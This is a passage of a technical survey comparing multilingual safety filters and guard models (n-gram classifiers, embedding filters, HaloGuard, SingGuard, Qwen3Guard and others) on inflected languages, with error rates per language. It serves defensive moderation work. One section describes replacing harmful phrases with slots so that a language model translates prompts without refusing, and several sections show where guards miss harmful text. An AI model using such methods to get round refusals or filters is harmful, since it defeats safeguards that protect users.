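| Turkish *kitap*, "book" | *kitaplarımızdan*, "from our books" | 4 of 5 |
| | *kitabı*, "the book" (object) | 3 of 5 |
| | *kitapçı*, "bookseller" | 4 of 5 |
| Finnish *katu*, "street" | *kadulla*, "on the street" | 1 of 4 |
| | *katumus*, "remorse" | 3 of 4 |
| Russian *drug*, "friend" | *druz'ya*, "friends" | 2 of 4 |
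| | *drugoy*, "other" | 3 of 4 |
| Arabic *kitāb*, "book" | *wa-bi-kitābihim*, "and with their book" | 2 of 4 |
| | *kutub*, "books" | 1 of 4 |
| | *kitāba*, "writing" | 3 of 4 |

N-grams work well for suffixes and clitics but poorly for changes inside the stem. In every language in the table, a different word scores at least as high as any inflected form, so a filter that relied on overlap alone would make the same mistakes as prefix matching. Shorter n-grams would raise the Arabic overlap, since *kutub* contains three of the five two-character n-grams of *kitāb*, but many unrelated words also contain three of them.

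A classifier avoids some of these mistakes by learning from labelled texts how much each n-gram matters:

score = *b* + Σ *w*ᵍ *x*ᵍ

Here *x*ᵍ measures how prominent n-gram *g* is in the text, *w*ᵍ is its learned weight and *b* is a constant. The filter flags the text if the score is above zero. A common way to choose the weights is a support vector machine (SVM), which sets the boundary to leave the widest gap between harmful and harmless examples. If *katu* were a harmful word, the later n-grams of *katumus* could acquire negative weights and cancel the effect of those it shares with *katu*. *Kutub* would need its own labelled examples, because those of *kitāb* help so little.

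### OffensEval 2020

Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, report the results of OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive posts in five languages.

| Language | Training texts | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.1 million, labelled by software | 0.920 |
| Arabic | 8,000 | 0.902 |
| Greek | 8,743 | 0.852 |
| Turkish | 31,756 | 0.826 |
| Danish | 2,961 | 0.812 |

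The ranking is weak evidence about the effect of word forms. Danish, which has fairly simple inflection, came last, but it also had the least training data. The organisers also chose the texts differently for each language. They drew the Turkish tweets from the general Twitter stream but kept only Arabic tweets that used *yā*, the "O" of direct address, at least twice. For English, they used software to find the offensive test tweets and then checked them by hand, which probably favoured clear cases.

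Comparisons within one language are more useful. *WOLI at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Otiefy, Abdelmalek and El Hosary, 2020) describes an Arabic SVM that used sequences of one to six characters and one to five words. It came tenth, with a macro-F1 of 0.869. A simpler classifier that used only single words scored 0.837 on the same training data. When both were trained on only the organisers' data, about half as much, the gap widened to 0.856 against 0.766. The two classifiers also used different learning methods, but a wider gap with less data makes sense, because n-grams should help most when the training data contain few forms of each word.

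Despite its macro-F1 of 0.869, the SVM also missed 103 of the 402 offensive tweets (26%), and it wrongly flagged 58 of the 1,598 others (3.6%). The two best Arabic systems both used BERT. One of them, described in *ALT at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Hassan, Samih and colleagues, 2020), combined BERT with an SVM and a neural network and finished 0.0001 behind the winner.

The system that won on Turkish had no component specific to the language. The Galileo team took XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, and trained it further on the competition's data for all five languages. It scored 0.826, while two teams from Turkey that used Turkish resources scored 0.817 and 0.814. The differences are small, but even in 2020 a developer could match language-specific work on Turkish with a multilingual model and enough labelled data.

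### Turkish search queries

A large labelled dataset can also make up for a crude treatment of word forms. For *A Comparison of Machine Learning Techniques for Turkish Profanity Detection*, Soykan, Karsak and colleagues (2022) labelled 392,806 queries from a search engine run by the phone company Turkcell. The typical query had three words, and 16.4% of the queries were profane. Their simplest good classifier was an SVM that counted whole words, so it treated *kitap* and *kitabı* as unrelated.

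| Classifier | Precision | Miss rate | F1 | Time for 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on whole words | 98% | 13% | 0.92 | 0.17 seconds |
| BERT | 96% | 10% | 0.93 | 5.0 seconds |
| Sinkaf, SVM version | 75% | 82% | 0.30 | – |
| Sinkaf, BERT version | 80% | 59% | 0.48 | – |

Sinkaf, a public Turkish profanity filter, uses the same two kinds of model, an SVM and BERT, but different training data. On these queries, the training data mattered far more than the kind of model. Part of the difference may be because Sinkaf's developers defined profanity differently.

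Reducing words to stems or lemmas left the SVM's F1 at 0.91 in cross-validation and raised a weaker classifier's score from 0.86 to 0.87. Automatic spelling correction lowered the SVM's score to 0.88 because it turned misspelled profanities into other words. With more than 350,000 training queries, the SVM had presumably seen the common forms of most profane words. Soykan and colleagues found that it missed profane words that had uncommon suffixes or were joined to another word, and that the additional queries BERT caught were of these kinds. Rich morphology therefore did cause misses, but BERT caught only about three more in every hundred profane queries. The classifiers were tested on short queries in which a single word usually determines the label, so the gap could differ for longer messages.

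### Word vectors

An n-gram classifier learns only from labelled texts. Word vectors, or word embeddings, let a filter use unlabelled text as well, because the software learns each word's vector from the words around it. The basic version of this method gives every spelling a separate vector, so a rare form such as *kitaplarımızdan* gets a poor vector, or none if it never appeared in the training text.

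Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, introduced the method now known as fastText, which builds a word's vector from its parts:

*u*(word) = Σ *z*(*g*), summed over the word's n-grams *g*

The n-grams are three to six characters long, counting the marks for the start and end of the word, and the whole word is included as one more part. Training adjusts the vectors *z* so that each word predicts the words near it more strongly than it predicts words drawn at random. Software can then compute a vector for a word that was not in the training data by adding up the vectors of its n-grams.

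*Kitap* has 15 parts and *kitaplarımızdan* has 55, and they share ten. If all the parts had vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, as random vectors nearly are, the cosine similarity of the two words would be 10/√(15 × 55), or 0.35. It would be about 0.1 for *kitāb* and *kutub*, and 0.54 for *kitap* and *kitapçı*, "bookseller". Training changes these values and can bring the vectors of *kitāb* and *kutub* closer together if both words are common, because they appear in similar contexts. A rare broken plural shares few n-grams with its singular and gives the model few contexts to learn from.

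Bojanowski and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia and compared their similarities with human ratings of word pairs. The table gives rank correlations multiplied by 100. In the middle column, words missing from the training text had an empty vector.

| Language | Plain vectors | With n-grams, known words only | With n-grams, all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51 | 54 | 55 |
| Russian | 59 | 60 | 66 |
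| German | 61 | 64 | 70 |
| English, common words | 72 | 71 | 71 |

Most of the gain in Russian came from words that the plain method could not represent, while most of the gain in Arabic came from words already in the training text. FastText also helps when text is scarce. Its vectors scored 66 when trained on 5% of the German Wikipedia, while an older method scored 62 when trained on all of it. The experiments did not include Turkish or Finnish.

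Character n-grams capture grammar better than meaning. They raised Czech accuracy from 52.8% to 77.8% on analogy questions about grammar, such as singular to plural. On analogy questions about meaning, accuracy rose two points in Czech and fell four in German.

Nearest neighbours show the same tendency. In English examples that Bojanowski and colleagues picked by hand, the neighbours of *micromanaging* were *micromanage* and *micromanaged*, whereas plain vectors gave *defang* and *internalise*. For *dendritic* they were *dendrite* and *dendrites* instead of *epithelial* and the name of a protein. This helps a filter recognise new forms of a listed word, but it is less useful to a moderator searching for related insults, since the first few dozen neighbours of a Finnish noun could all be forms of that noun.

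The text used to train the vectors also matters. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* compared several kinds of input for classifying tweets.

| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical features | 68.5% | 35.3% | 46.6 |
| Ready-made fastText vectors | 76.7% | 43.5% | 55.5 |
| fastText vectors trained on the labelled tweets | 82.1% | 68.1% | 74.4 |
| Mazajak word vectors | 88.6% | 72.4% | 79.7 |
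| AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT | 84.6% | 82.4% | 83.2 |

The classifier was an SVM in every row except the third and last. The Mazajak vectors, trained on text similar to the tweets, had recall 29 points higher than the ready-made fastText vectors. N-grams could not make up for training text that lacked the vocabulary and dialects of Twitter. AraBERT had the highest recall even though it was not trained on social media. Unlike word vectors, it takes account of the sentence around each word.

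### Sentence embeddings and thresholds

A sentence-embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, often by computing a vector for each token in context and averaging them. The filter compares this vector with those of stored examples or passes it to a small classifier. An unfamiliar word form changes only part of the average, and the neighbouring words help to show what it means. Multilingual embedding models also place translations close together, so a classifier trained only on English labels can work in Finnish (zero-shot transfer).

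The vector can also come from the chatbot's internal state, as in *PGuard*. The filter's accuracy on an inflected language then depends on how well the chatbot represents that language.

Using the same threshold for all languages can cause a filter to miss harmful texts in one language and flag harmless texts in another. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless texts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the averages differ between three languages as follows (invented values).

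| Language | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 9% | 9% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 37% | 1% |
| C | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1% | 37% |
| B, with its own threshold | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 9% | 9% |

The AUC is 0.97 in all three languages. With the shared threshold, however, the filter lets through four times as much harmful text in language B as in language A, and it flags more than a third of harmless messages in language C.

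As with a perplexity filter, a developer can equalise false-positive rates across languages by setting each language's threshold from harmless text alone. With a sample of 1,000 messages and a target rate of 1%, only ten messages score above the threshold, so the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Equalising miss rates requires labelled harmful text in each language, which is harder to obtain. If harmful and harmless scores overlap more in one language than in another, no choice of thresholds can equalise both error rates.

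### MuTox and the word lists

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) compares a sentence-embedding classifier with the ETOX word-list detector in 30 languages. Native speakers labelled 20,000 short recordings in English, 20,000 in Spanish and 4,000 in each of the other 28 languages. The MuTox classifier has about 600,000 parameters and uses embeddings from SONAR, a model that covers 200 written languages. The researchers trained one version on English and Spanish labels only and another on labels from all 30 languages, including roughly 1,200 to 1,500 recordings for each of the other 28.

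The figures below are for automatic transcripts of the test recordings. MuTox's recall is measured at 40% precision for English and 30% for every other language.

| Language | ETOX precision | ETOX recall | MuTox recall, English and Spanish labels | MuTox recall, all labels | MuTox AUC, English and Spanish labels | MuTox AUC, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 17% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
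| Turkish | 12% | 16% | 12% | 47% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 19% | 47% | 52% | 63% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 21% | 4% | 15% | 53% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| English | 40% | 31% | – | 67% | – | 0.75 |

With labels from all languages, MuTox found more toxic recordings than ETOX in each of these five languages and was at least as precise. ETOX does well on profanity but poorly on hate speech and threats, which often contain no word on its list, so word forms explain only part of the difference.

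Finnish, whose words can take thousands of forms, had the highest AUC of all 30 languages. Its AUC was already 0.90 without any Finnish labels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rich morphology defeats embedding filters. Turkish and Arabic improved much more with labels in their own languages, as one would expect if scarce data were a main cause of their low scores.

The Finnish figures probably overstate how well both filters work, though. The researchers used ETOX to help choose which recordings to label, so the test contains many sentences with listed words and few toxic ones that ETOX would miss. ETOX also flagged more than half of the harmless Finnish recordings, judging from its precision and recall.

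Measuring recall at a fixed precision also gives each language its own threshold, so MuTox might do worse with a shared one. The test sets are small too. The Turkish one has 107 toxic recordings, and the development set had 53. A version of MuTox that works directly on sound, without Turkish labels, had a recall of 13% on the development set and 93% on the test set. A difference of a few points between languages is therefore weak evidence that MuTox works better in one than in the other.

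### LionGuard 2 and Tamil

Singapore's government technology agency built LionGuard 2, which uses a single threshold, to filter chatbot prompts and answers (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *LIONGUARD 2*). It passes a 3,072-number embedding from a commercial OpenAI model to a classifier with 0.85 million parameters. The developers trained the classifier on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. The training set had no translated text, and Chinese, Malay and Tamil appeared only where writers had mixed them into Singlish, the local form of English.

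On RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test, its F1 was 88.1 in Singlish and 66.6 in Tamil. Its scores in Malay and Chinese were 87.8 and 78.4, but two tables in the paper differ on which score belongs to which language. On two other local tests, it scored 64.5 and 71.5 in Tamil and above 92 in the other three languages.

Tamil is agglutinative, but it also has its own script and was rare in the training data, so this gap cannot be attributed to word forms alone. When Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on embeddings from other companies' models, the Tamil F1 fell to between 3.8 and 56.4. The lowest score came from a Cohere model that reached 61.1 in Singlish. An F1 of 3.8 means that the filter missed almost all the harmful Tamil texts or that almost everything it flagged was harmless. If it gave every Tamil text a low score, a separate threshold for Tamil might recover much of the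 loss, but F1 at one threshold is not enough to tell whether the scores were low.

Adding training examples that a language model had translated into Tamil made the results worse. The developers suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong. They plan to collect better Tamil examples and to try other ways of splitting Tamil words into tokens.

Random changes to capitals, punctuation and spelling did far less harm. They lowered LionGuard 2's F1 in Singlish from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI's moderation service dropped from 64.0 to 52.2. Embedding filters can thus tolerate unfamiliar letter sequences in a language they handle well. This is only indirect evidence about inflection, because inflections carry grammatical meaning and typos don't.

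### CREST

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to build a safety classifier for 100 languages using labelled data in 13. They translated the same prompts into each language, averaged the XLM-R embeddings for each language, and used these averages to group the languages into eight clusters. One cluster includes Finnish, Russian, Czech and Hungarian, and another includes Turkish, Arabic, Persian and Georgian, so the clusters do not follow types of morphology. They then chose one or two languages with plenty of text from each cluster, translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them, and trained XLM-R to label prompts as safe or unsafe.

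Finnish, Russian and Arabic were among the 13 training languages, but the paper gives only an average for the group. It lists Turkish as supported but doesn't test it. The closest substitutes for these missing scores are those for the 11 languages that Bansal and Mishra left out of training and tested separately. The table shows F1 for English and five of those 11 languages, first averaged over six tests and then on Aegis, a test that includes safe prompts.

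| Language | Smaller model, average | Larger model, average | Smaller model, Aegis | Larger model, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 83.7 | 86.3 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Slovenian | 82.2 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| Georgian | 80.8 | 85.0 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| Javanese | 85.7 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Thai | 77.7 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 79.8 |
| Icelandic | 78.5 | 82.6 | 75.5 | 78.0 |

Morphology may contribute to Icelandic's low scores, but it does not explain how the languages rank. Bansal and Mishra attribute the low scores to Icelandic's complex morphology, which makes the tokenizer split words into many pieces. But Slovenian and Georgian also inflect heavily, and both did better. Thai hardly inflects at all and had the lowest average with the smaller model.

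Labels in the target language added little. A model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese, and in Sindhi the Hindi model scored slightly higher (86.1 compared with 85.6). A developer could therefore avoid much of the per-language engineering by labelling one language from each cluster.

The averages can mislead because four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts. A filter cannot produce false positives on these tests, so one that flagged everything would score 100. Precision is always 100%, so recall is F1 / (2 − F1). On HarmBench, one of the four, the smaller model's F1 scores of 80.9 in English, 91.5 in Javanese and 70.9 in Thai correspond to miss rates of about 32%, 16% and 45%. The model scores higher in Javanese than in English on HarmBench but four points lower on Aegis, which suggests that it flags Javanese prompts more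 readily whether or not they are harmful. A separate threshold for Javanese could correct that.

All the non-English versions of these tests are machine translations, like the training data. Translation systems tend to produce standard wording and common word forms, so the results may overstate how well CREST handles what people actually type. CREST did much worse on a set of harmful questions about local cultures that were not translated from the usual English tests. By the same calculation, the smaller model missed about 47% of these questions and the larger one about 60%.

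## Guard models and translation into English

Like CREST, most multilingual guard models learned to recognise unsafe prompts from machine translations. They differ from CREST mainly in size and in how they produce a decision. A guard model is usually a full language model with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters. It often receives a written safety policy along with the text, and it generates its label as text. An operator can also translate each message into English and run an English filter on the result.

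### From prompt to label

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, describe a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group that works on text and images. Its prompt contains instructions, a list of rules in ordinary language, the text to check and the required output format. The guard generates "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the title of the rule that the text breaks. Software can turn the first word into a confidence score by comparing the probabilities of the two labels:

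confidence(unsafe) = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. When the confidence is too low, SingGuard can go through the rules one at a time in writing before it decides. This takes an average of 7.3 seconds per text, compared with 0.43 seconds for an immediate label, and raises the average F1 on text prompts only slightly, from 0.874 to 0.879.

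An operator can add a rule without retraining the guard. A rule against discussing books would in principle cover *kitap*, *kitabı* and *kitaplarımızdan* without listing any of them, but the guard does not apply new rules reliably. When Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on texts that became unsafe only because of an added rule, it flagged 54% when it gave a label immediately and 57% when it wrote out its reasoning.

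Developers train a guard by showing it labelled texts and adjusting it to make the correct label more probable. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, gives the usual training objective:

loss = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Here *x* is the prompt and the *y* are the tokens of the correct label. If the label is one token, the loss is 1.39 when the model gives it a probability of 0.25 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. The smaller HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters and trained on 1.2 million labelled prompts in eight hours on two GPUs.

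Before that training, the underlying language model learned from unlabelled text that *kitap* and *kitabı* are related, so a labelled example with one form also affects how the guard treats the other. The guard also uses the rest of the sentence as evidence. This works less well for new slang, just as GPT-4 fell further behind native speakers on invented Turkish and Finnish roots than on real ones.

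A guard model can still behave like a blocklist if certain words occur only in its harmful training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and much of their vocabulary, such as an arsonist's question with a fire investigator's. The shared words do not predict the label, so the guard has to use the rest of the sentence. This should also make it less dependent on particular word forms, although the paper does not test that.

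### Translating the training data

HaloGuard's developers generated their training prompts in English, then used language models to translate harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts into 46 other languages, including Modern Standard Arabic. English makes up 37% of the training set, or about 460,000 prompts. Nineteen of the other languages, mostly European and including Finnish, Turkish and Russian, together make up 25%, or roughly 16,000 prompts per language.

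An early version translated only the harmful prompts. The guard then learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Translating both sides of each pair reduced the problem. This error was unrelated to word forms, and the guard would still have passed a test that contained only harmful Chinese prompts.

Translation also changes the tone of a text. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, language models turn slang and curt messages into polished, formal prose unless told not to. The developers therefore had the translating model name the style of the original before translating. A second model then compared each harmful translation with the English and rejected any that softened or summarised the request.

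Some models refused to translate harmful text, and these refusals typically removed 5–20% of the harmful prompts in a language. One refusal, written in Swahili, initially entered the training data as a harmless prompt. The developers now compare the embedding of each translation with those of 16 typical refusals and discard the translation if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.72. Refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations 0.40 to 0.61.

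These checks are weakest in the languages with the least data. In a trial with Amharic, the second model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied instead on simpler filters for refusals and repetitive text.

Other guards use variations of this method. Bai and colleagues extended Chinese and English data to more languages and checked that each translation still matched its label. PolyGuard, an academic guard for 17 languages, combines collected data with translations by language models. Yang, Dan and colleagues introduced MrGuard in 2025. They trained it on synthetic prompts adapted to different languages and cultures, and it generates written reasoning before giving a label.

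### Templates and case endings

Developers can turn a small set of prompts into a large one by replacing some words with slots and filling each slot in many ways. This is simple in English, where almost any noun can follow "Tell me about …" unchanged. In other languages, the noun may have to be in a particular case.

| Language | "Tell me about …" | With a noun | What changes in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
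| Finnish | *kerro minulle …* | *kadusta*, from *katu*, "street" | The ending and the stem |
| Russian | *rasskazhi mne o …* | *o druge*, from *drug*, "friend" | The ending |
| Russian | | *ob ulitse*, from *ulitsa*, "street" | The ending and the preposition |
| Turkish | *bana … hakkında bilgi ver* | *kitap hakkında*, from *kitap*, "book" | Nothing |
| Arabic | *akhbirnī ʿan …* | *ʿan al-kitāb*, from *kitāb*, "book" | Only the joined article, "the" |

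A template with the Finnish ending *-sta* built in correctly turns *auto* into *autosta* but produces the incorrect *katusta* for *katu*. A developer could instead choose only wordings that take the dictionary form, as the Turkish one does. The grammar would then be correct, but the guard's training data would contain few of the other forms, which real users write most often.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started with 2,500 harmful English prompts and had a language model replace the harmful phrases with labelled slots. This made the rest of each prompt harmless enough for the model to translate without refusing. The model then filled the slots directly in the target language, inflecting the words as it wrote. It produced harmful and harmless fillings for each template and, in some cases, names of local groups or institutions. When it inserted a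 local name, it could also reword the surrounding sentence.

Another language model originally checked the grammar. In a German audit, most of what it flagged was correct, and it sometimes introduced errors, so the researchers removed the check. In a later study, fluent speakers made 600 judgements in 11 languages and rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. A guard trained on those labels could therefore learn to let through some prompts that people consider harmful.

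The method produced 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The harmful slots contain more than 2.8 million distinct entries, about 70% of the total, and Neuwinger and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between languages with a lot of text online and those with little. Such a percentage depends on whether different forms of a word count separately. Suppose ten Finnish slots contain two nouns in five forms each. Diversity is 100% if we count spellings but 20% if we count lemmas. Counting stems would only partly correct this, because simple stemmers separate some forms of the same word and merge some different words. Diversity counts are therefore hard to compare between Finnish and English, even after stemming.

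Neuwinger and colleagues used the prompts to train chat models to refuse, not to train guards. Their results still suggest that safety training carries over between languages, because unsafe answers fell by nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. They also found that English scores poorly predicted scores in other languages. One version of the Olmo model answered none of 200 English prompts unsafely but 13.7% of their translations. Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English prompts and 5.3% of the translations.

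### Comparing the guards

Most developers of multilingual guards report results on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. It consists mainly of human-checked machine translations from WildGuardMix, an English data set, along with some real multilingual conversations. It includes Russian and Arabic but not Finnish or Turkish. The scores below are for prompts only. The first and fourth come from *HaloGuard 1.0* and the others from Bai and colleagues.

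| Guard | Languages | Multilingual training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 17 | Collected and translated | 87.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict | 119, counting dialects | Collected and synthetic | 87.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, loose | 119, counting dialects | Collected and synthetic | 84.1 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 4 billion | 47 | Synthetic English, translated | 88.0 |
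| SingGuard, 8 billion | Chinese, English and others | Collected and synthetic, partly translated | 88.0 |

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as unsafe in its strict setting and safe in its loose setting. Excluding the loose setting, the guards score within a point of one another, which is too close to rank them. The two papers may also average the scores differently. Neither comparison includes MrGuard, though its developers report a lead of more than 15% over earlier guards in their own tests.

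Errors in the English labels add more uncertainty. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard's apparent mistakes on English tests and concluded that the test label was wrong in 51.5% of them. One of the prompts labelled harmful was "Tell me a joke about men". The developers may have been generous in judging their own guard, but any mislabelled English prompt keeps its wrong label in every translation. The guards also share some data with the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes PolyGuardPrompts as drawn from a separate English source, but it lists 49,550 WildGuard examples among the texts used as models for its own prompts.

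*HaloGuard 1.0* breaks its multilingual results down by language group. It presents them as a separate evaluation, but they appear to come from PolyGuardPrompts too. Weighting each group by its number of languages in that benchmark reproduces the published overall averages for both sizes of the guard. For example, the larger guard's false-positive rates average (16.1 + 3 × 17.6 + 17.8 + 10 × 12.7 + 60.7 + 52.6) / 17, or 19.2%. If the results do come from PolyGuardPrompts, four of the groups contain a single language each.

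| Languages | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 16.1% | 90.3 |
| Ten European languages, including Russian, Polish and Czech | 1.3% | 12.7% | 91.6 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.9% | 17.6% | 88.6 |
| Arabic | 2.6% | 17.8% | 88.2 |
| Hindi | 9.3% | 60.7% | 67.0 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 52.6% | 68.4 |

Rich morphology does not explain this ranking. Thai hardly inflects its words and has the highest miss rate, while the European group, which includes three heavily inflected Slavic languages, has a higher F1 than English. The result for Russian could be worse than the average, but even if the guard missed nothing in the other nine languages, its miss rate in Russian could not be much above 13%.

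The report's text gives a more pessimistic account of these results. It compares them with an English false-positive rate of 2.4% and concludes that the guard flags too much harmless text in every other group. But the English rate in the same table is 16.1%, and only Hindi and Thai stand out against that.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the poor results in these two groups partly to their small share of harmful training examples, although that share is larger for them (28.7% for Indian languages and 30.1% for South-East Asian ones) than for the East Asian, European and Arabic-script groups (25–28%), which did well. The report also mentions that more translations were lost to refusals, which may be a better explanation. Scarce data may also help explain PolyGuard's many misses in native-script Bangla, which is not among the 17 languages of its benchmark.

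### RTP-LX

All four main languages appear in Microsoft's *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), a test of toxic text in 28 languages. It began with 1,000 English prompts from Reddit. One professional translator per language "transcreated" them, replacing references and expressions with local equivalents where a literal translation would not work. The Arabic texts include Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi dialects.

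The team also added 50 to 100 new prompts in most languages. Each had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English and about something offensive in the local culture. The translators wrote a harmless continuation for each prompt, and GPT-4 generated a toxic one. Three people then rated each text for toxicity and seven specific harms, including insults, bias and violence.

De Wynter and colleagues first applied the Toxicity-200 word lists, flagging any text with an exact match.

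| Texts | Share flagged by the word lists |
|---|---|
| Toxic prompts, average over languages | 24.3% |
| Japanese, the lowest | 10% |
| Thai, the highest | 46% |
| Harmless continuations | about 0% |

The figures for Finnish, Turkish, Russian and Arabic appear only in a chart without printed values, but all four must lie between those for Japanese and Thai. The lists' flag rate was about eight percentage points lower for the locally written prompts than for the transcreated ones, which is unsurprising because the local prompts contain no profanity.

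The three-quarters of the text that the lists missed includes much that they were not meant to catch. Half of the original English prompts were not openly toxic, and the team chose them because they led to toxic continuations. Even a list with every form of every insult would have missed many of these prompts. The high figure for Thai fits the idea that word lists work better in languages with little inflection, but the length of the Thai list and the lack of spaces between Thai words could also explain it.

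The commercial baseline was Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service. Its scores agreed with the human ratings more often than those of any of the ten language models tested, and it flagged almost none of the harmless continuations. But it covered only four of the eight kinds of harm. Simple agreement can also be misleading when most texts have the same label, so de Wynter and colleagues also reported a version of Cohen's kappa:

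κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If people rate 90 of 100 texts as free of a certain harm and a filter rates all 100 as free of it, they agree on 90%. Chance would also produce 90% agreement, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. The version used for RTP-LX also penalises large differences in rating more than small ones. Human raters averaged 0.62 with one another, and GPT-4 Turbo came closest, at about 0.40. The original Llama Guard had the highest simple agreement of the ten models but nearly the lowest κ.

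Every model agreed less with the human raters in languages with less text online, by up to about 10%. Arabic is in the group with the most text, and Finnish, Turkish and Russian are in the next, so the groups do not correspond to types of morphology. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and most were not built for moderation.

Bai and colleagues tested newer guards on RTP-LX and PolyGuardPrompts. The miss rates below are calculated from the recall they report, and the false-positive rates from accuracy, precision and recall. All figures are for prompts and combine all languages.

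| Guard | F1, PolyGuardPrompts | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1, RTP-LX | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.84 | 25% | 3% | 0.52 | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.88 | 13% | 9% | 0.86 | 17% | 29% |
| SingGuard 8B | 0.88 | 11% | 10% | 0.89 | 14% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.72 | 42% | 2% | 0.45 | 71% | 4% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.80 | 21% | 15% | 0.88 | 7% | 61% |

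Qwen3Guard's drop from 0.84 to 0.52 on real multilingual text occurs only in the loose setting, which counts "controversial" prompts as safe. The difference between the two settings means that the guard labelled about 48% of the toxic RTP-LX prompts "controversial" rather than "safe".

The two tests also contain different kinds of prompts. PolyGuardPrompts contains requests that a chatbot should not fulfil, while many RTP-LX prompts are insults or hateful remarks that request nothing. HaloGuard's developers left RTP-LX out of their evaluation because their guard is designed to label a bare insult as safe. Results for chatbot answers also suggest that the languages are not the main problem. In the loose setting, Qwen3Guard caught 71% of the harmful answers in PolyGuardPrompts and 85% in RTP-LX.

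High F1 scores on RTP-LX are not very informative because about 75% of the prompts in this version of the test are toxic. A filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86, the same F1 as Qwen3Guard's strict setting. IBM's Granite Guardian scored slightly higher while flagging 61% of the harmless prompts. An operator choosing a guard for Finnish or Turkish would need the false positive and false negative rates for that language, which combined results do not show.

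### Translating each message into English

An operator can avoid training a multilingual guard by translating every message and using an English classifier. The translation system handles the word forms, turning *kitaplarımızdan* into "from our books" and *kadulla* into "on the street", so the classifier only has to process English. Translation can also resolve ambiguities that a lemmatiser cannot, because it uses the whole sentence to determine whether Turkish *koyun* means "sheep" or "put".

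How well this works depends on how often the harm survives translation. Let *t* be the share of harmful messages that are still recognisably harmful in English, and *r* the recall of the English classifier on those messages. If the classifier catches none of the rest,

recall of the pipeline = *t* × *r*

As an invented example, suppose the English classifier has a recall of 90% and a multilingual guard has a recall of 80% on the original Finnish. Translating into English then catches more harmful messages only if at least 89% of them keep their meaning (0.80 / 0.90). For a language where the guard's recall is only 50%, the threshold falls to 56%. But languages with poor guards often have poor translation systems too, because both depend on how much text is available.

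Bell, Sánchez and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). Translation followed by classification did better in 13 of 16 languages than classifiers trained on data unlike the test texts. The benefit was larger for languages with more resources and better translation systems, as the calculation above suggests. Ordinary English classifiers generally did better on the translations than large language models asked to judge them. A classifier trained on labelled messages from the operator's own platform has a considerable advantage, and these results do not show that translation would beat it.

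Another option is to translate the training data once. In *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation* (2023), Eskelinen, Silvala and colleagues translated a large set of labelled English comments into Finnish and trained a classifier on it. This worked better than training XLM-R on the English comments and applying it to Finnish, including on comments originally written in Finnish on the forum Suomi24. Finnish morphology therefore did not prevent a classifier from learning from translations. The method required a translation system and a labelled Finnish test set, but no Finnish morphological analyser or hand-labelled Finnish training data.

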